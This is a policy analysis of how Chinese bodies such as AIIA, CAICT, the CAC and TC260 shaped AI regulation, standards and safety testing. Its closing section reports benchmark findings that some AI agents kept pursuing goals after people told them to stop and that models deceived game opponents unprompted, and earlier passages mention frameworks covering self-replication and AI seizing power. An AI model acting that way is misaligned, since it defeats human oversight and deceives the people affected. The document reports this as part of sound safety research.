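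The evidence that AIIA influenced regulation is weaker for deepfakes, because regulators acted first. In November 2019 the CAC and two other agencies banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on fabricated video and audio. AIIA's committee began collecting examples of deepfake software two months later. Its work on detection may have helped the CAC write the fuller regulation of 2022, which requires watermarks and calls for a person's consent before someone edits their face, but Sheehan doesn't trace any clause of that regulation to the committee.

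The title of China's deep synthesis regulation has been traced to Tencent. In May 2020, the company's policy institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. The CAC adopted the term in January 2022 and defined it broadly enough to cover AI-generated text as well as fake faces, which may have been more regulation than Tencent wanted. This is the best-documented case of a company shaping these rules, and Tencent did it through its own policy institute, not through AIIA.

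The worker protections had the most visible effect on engineering. The exposé, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, described delivery riders running red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines. Advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the public outcry had led to the clause on workers. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told him in July 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. The platform Meituan says it now calculates four delivery times and gives riders the longest. Public anger and separate government guidance on delivery work also pushed the platforms in this direction, and riders may not be much better off. Still, Meituan's new method is a specific technical change that followed a specific demand, and nothing comparable links AIIA's pledges to a company's work.

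Regulators weakened one of AIIA's ideas before it became law. Under AIIA's Joint Pledge, companies would test their algorithms so that they don't discriminate by race, gender, age or religion. The CAC's draft rules barred discriminatory or biased user tags, but the final version dropped that language and kept a ban on unreasonable price differences between customers.

Where the Joint Pledge and the rules agree, both may have drawn on ideas that were common in 2019, so an official who wanted explainable algorithms in 2021 could have got the idea from sources other than AIIA. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reported that universities, institutes and companies had released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May, six days before AIIA's draft. On 17 June the government's expert committee on AI governance, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), issued eight principles.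 Like the pledge, they cover explainability, controllability, privacy, accountability and platform monopolies. They also call for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI.

Singer's claim that AIIA's recommendations "formed the foundation" for the two regulations seems too strong. Sheehan himself concludes only that the committee gave the CAC a chance to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. The CAC may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation, and AIIA's committee was one channel among many. AIIA's texts did give companies an early view of the law, but largely because the future regulator had commissioned the work.

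This makes the precedent less useful for the December 2024 commitments, since there is no sign that the CAC asked for them. The two efforts are linked through Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee and also heads AIIA's safety governance committee. But the promise to red-team every release had not become law by early 2026. In an interview that ChinAI summarised at that time, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. It may be too early to conclude that the promise won't become law, because 31 months passed between the draft Joint Pledge and the final rules on recommendation algorithms.

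CAICT's advice to companies sometimes follows the CAC's rulemaking. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advises companies to watch for users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for instance by tracking how long they use it. The report cites draft rules on AI companions, which the CAC had released for comment on 27 December 2025. A company that acts on this advice is preparing for the CAC's rules, and CAICT at most relays them.

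### MIIT's standards

CAICT has a stronger position in standards because it is to run the secretariat of MIIT's AI standards committee. In July 2025 the committee published a guide to building a system of AI safety governance standards for industry and information technology. CAICT says the guide refines the structure of those standards. It is therefore mainly a plan for which standards to write, and it will affect companies through the individual standards that follow.

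CAICT leads work on an industry standard for a company's ability to manage the risks of AI systems. The standard covers organisation, procedures and risk controls at every stage of a system's life. CAICT reported in January 2026 that it had led the project's formal launch, so the standard was still at an early stage. MIIT's vice-minister, Xin Guobin, said in August 2026 that China had issued nearly 200 key AI standards, according to 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026). That total covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many concern safety.

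Chinese law treats industry standards as recommendations, but a customer can make one compulsory in practice, which allows CAICT to change how companies work without any new regulation. Suppose a state-owned bank will buy a model only from a developer that meets the risk management standard. A developer without a risk team would have to appoint one, write down its procedures and keep records of its assessments, or lose the contract.

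A standard on organisation and procedures would change a company's research much less than one on measuring deception, because a developer can meet it by hiring staff and documenting what they do. Measuring deception would require more research, and CAICT's position would let it propose a standard for that.

### Ethics reviews and the international action plan

MIIT and other ministries published draft measures on managing the ethics of AI research in August 2025. It is unclear whether CAICT helped write them. CAICT normally helps MIIT with drafting, but its January 2026 report lists the draft among government policies and doesn't claim to have worked on it. There is better evidence that CAICT helps carry out ethics policy. It is preparing the review and advice centre that MLex reported, and by August 2026 MIIT was organising trials of ethics review and related services in several cities.

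Ethics review could become CAICT's most direct route into research on severe risks. Zhang says regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Ethics review happens during research, so a reviewer can ask about an experiment long before there is a product to test. For example, a reviewer might ask a developer how it will contain an agent it is training to find software flaws. If CAICT's centre advised companies on what a good answer looks like, it could influence the experiment itself. But reviewers could limit themselves to privacy and bias, where they have more experience.

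MIIT's international plan supports work on the older topics. On 17 July 2026 the ministry and unnamed partners guided the release of an International Action Plan on AI Ethics Governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026). The plan calls on governments to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life and to sort risks by type and severity. It places no binding duties on companies, but MIIT next wants to encourage them to develop and share open-source technology for explainability, privacy and correcting bias. CAICT was already recommending all three in 2021. Xinhua's report mentions neither CAICT nor loss of control. CAICT may well have helped draft the plan, but the public evidence shows only that it works for the ministry and has long favoured the same research.

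In August 成都商报 reported a slightly different list of technical priorities from Xin: detecting deepfakes, protecting models and algorithms, and "value alignment". "Value alignment" could support research on whether models pursue their developers' goals, or work on making them repeat approved political values. Xin also promised to build and use a database of security flaws in AI products. CAICT had written in January that it was building an AI vulnerability database. If they are the same project, the ministry has adopted CAICT's database, though the ministry may have ordered it originally.

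CAICT and MIIT face competition on ethics from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. In May 2026 TC260 released guidelines on ethics and safety for organisations that develop, provide or use AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) quotes a description of them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they are not binding either. A company that wants to show good ethics can now choose between TC260's advice and that of CAICT and MIIT. TC260 also writes the tests for the CAC's filing process.

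### What companies would do without CAICT

A developer that ignored CAICT would still have to deal with the CAC. It would also find other advice in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 framework, and the test results published in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). CnAISDA, the network that CAICT belongs to, might also put pressure on it.

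| Source | What it asks of developers | Force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC filing | File the service and pass content tests | Binding for public services | Hardly any |
| TC260 framework | Take technical and management measures against a long list of risks | Voluntary | Weapons and loss of control |
| Shanghai AI Lab framework | Identify, measure and manage severe risks | Voluntary | Its main subject |
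| ForesightSafety Bench | Nothing, but it names the models it tests | Publicity | Loss of control, self-replication, dangerous science |
| CnAISDA | Little beyond the 2025 Commitments Framework | Voluntary | Discusses them abroad, runs no tests |

### The CAC's filing process

The CAC's filing system started as a simple register. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service can influence public opinion must submit basic information and a report assessing its own algorithm within ten working days of launch. A company that breaks this rule can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is a small amount for a large platform.

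The process became much stricter with generative AI. Sheehan found that in 2023 regulators began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made filing more like a licence. Under an October 2023 draft standard that quantified their expectations, no more than about 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. A developer whose model missed the threshold for answers would have to retrain it or improve its filters. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse.

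This overlaps heavily with the content part of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. A company can use the benchmark to help find problems before the CAC does, which saves time but doesn't change the company's goal.

The CAC's process leaves gaps that CAICT could fill. It applies to services for the public, so a model that a company uses only internally may never go through it. It also focuses on content, and a model that gives acceptable answers about politics can still write malware on request. CAICT's coding tests and the promise to red-team each release go beyond the filing tests as Sheehan describes them. If CAICT has changed what companies do, it is more likely to have done so in these areas than in political content or privacy.

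### Severe risks in other Chinese frameworks

TC260's framework of September 2024 divides AI risks into "inherent" ones in models, data and systems, and risks in how people apply AI. CAICT made a similar division three months later. Its security institute had already used the idea of inherent safety in 2020, so CAICT didn't simply copy TC260. People from the same small policy community probably contributed to both organizations' work.

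TC260 went further on weapons than AIIA's commitments did that December. It warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advises developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of their training sets and to get better at tracing how people use their systems. A developer that follows this advice needs someone who can recognise dangerous biological data. It may also need research on whether excluding the data works, since a model might infer the same knowledge from harmless textbooks.

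The framework is less practical about loss of control. The ethical risks it lists include AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take power from humans. The measures it offers against these risks are filtering data to prevent discrimination and having emergency controls in critical sectors, neither of which would help a developer find out whether its model can copy itself.

Shanghai AI Lab's framework includes the thresholds that AIIA left out, with "red lines" for risks that nobody should accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The lab's tests cover biological and chemical risks, collusion between AI systems, deception and self-replication, according to Tong and colleagues. Of the severe risks that the lab tests, CAICT has published results only for cyberattacks. It extended its own benchmark to deception and loss of control after the lab's framework was public. The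 lab can't make companies use its methods, but a team that wants to study these risks can start from its work without waiting for CAICT.

CnAISDA has less to offer developers. Singer and colleagues found that its main function in mid-2025 was to represent China in international discussions, and saw few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing models. They think a network suits the government because it doesn't have to pick one institute as the national leader on AI safety. CAICT is therefore a member of CnAISDA but doesn't control it. CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Its experts may matter more than the organisation, since several of them advise senior officials and could influence companies through future laws.

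### What ForesightSafety Bench adds

ForesightSafety Bench comes mainly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Tong and colleagues tested 22 Chinese and foreign models on 94 kinds of risk, with and without five methods of attack. The risks range from privacy and hate speech to robots, dangerous science and loss of human control. They published the benchmark online, so developers can run it themselves.

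They also named the models. Anthropic's Claude models did best, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's close behind. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, which the company had optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. DeepSeek could use this result to investigate why Speciale was less safe. CAICT's results are anonymous, which makes them much less useful to other developers.

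Nearly all the models did well on basic content safety and in tests for particular industries. They did much worse when they acted as agents, helped with science or dealt with people in social situations. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after people told them to stop. Models also deceived opponents in games without being told to. Yi Zeng, one of the lead researchers, has long warned about such risks. He also helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

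The good results on content safety help to estimate what Chinese companies would do without CAICT. Chinese models might do well on hate speech or privacy because of CAICT's tests or the CAC's filing process, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also did well, and they are designed for markets where neither applies. Customers, the press and foreign law seem to be enough to make a developer work on basic content safety, although not on the political content that only Chinese regulators care about. Models from both countries did badly at obeying instructions to stop when acting as agents, so none of these pressures had yet produced a solution for CAICT to spread.
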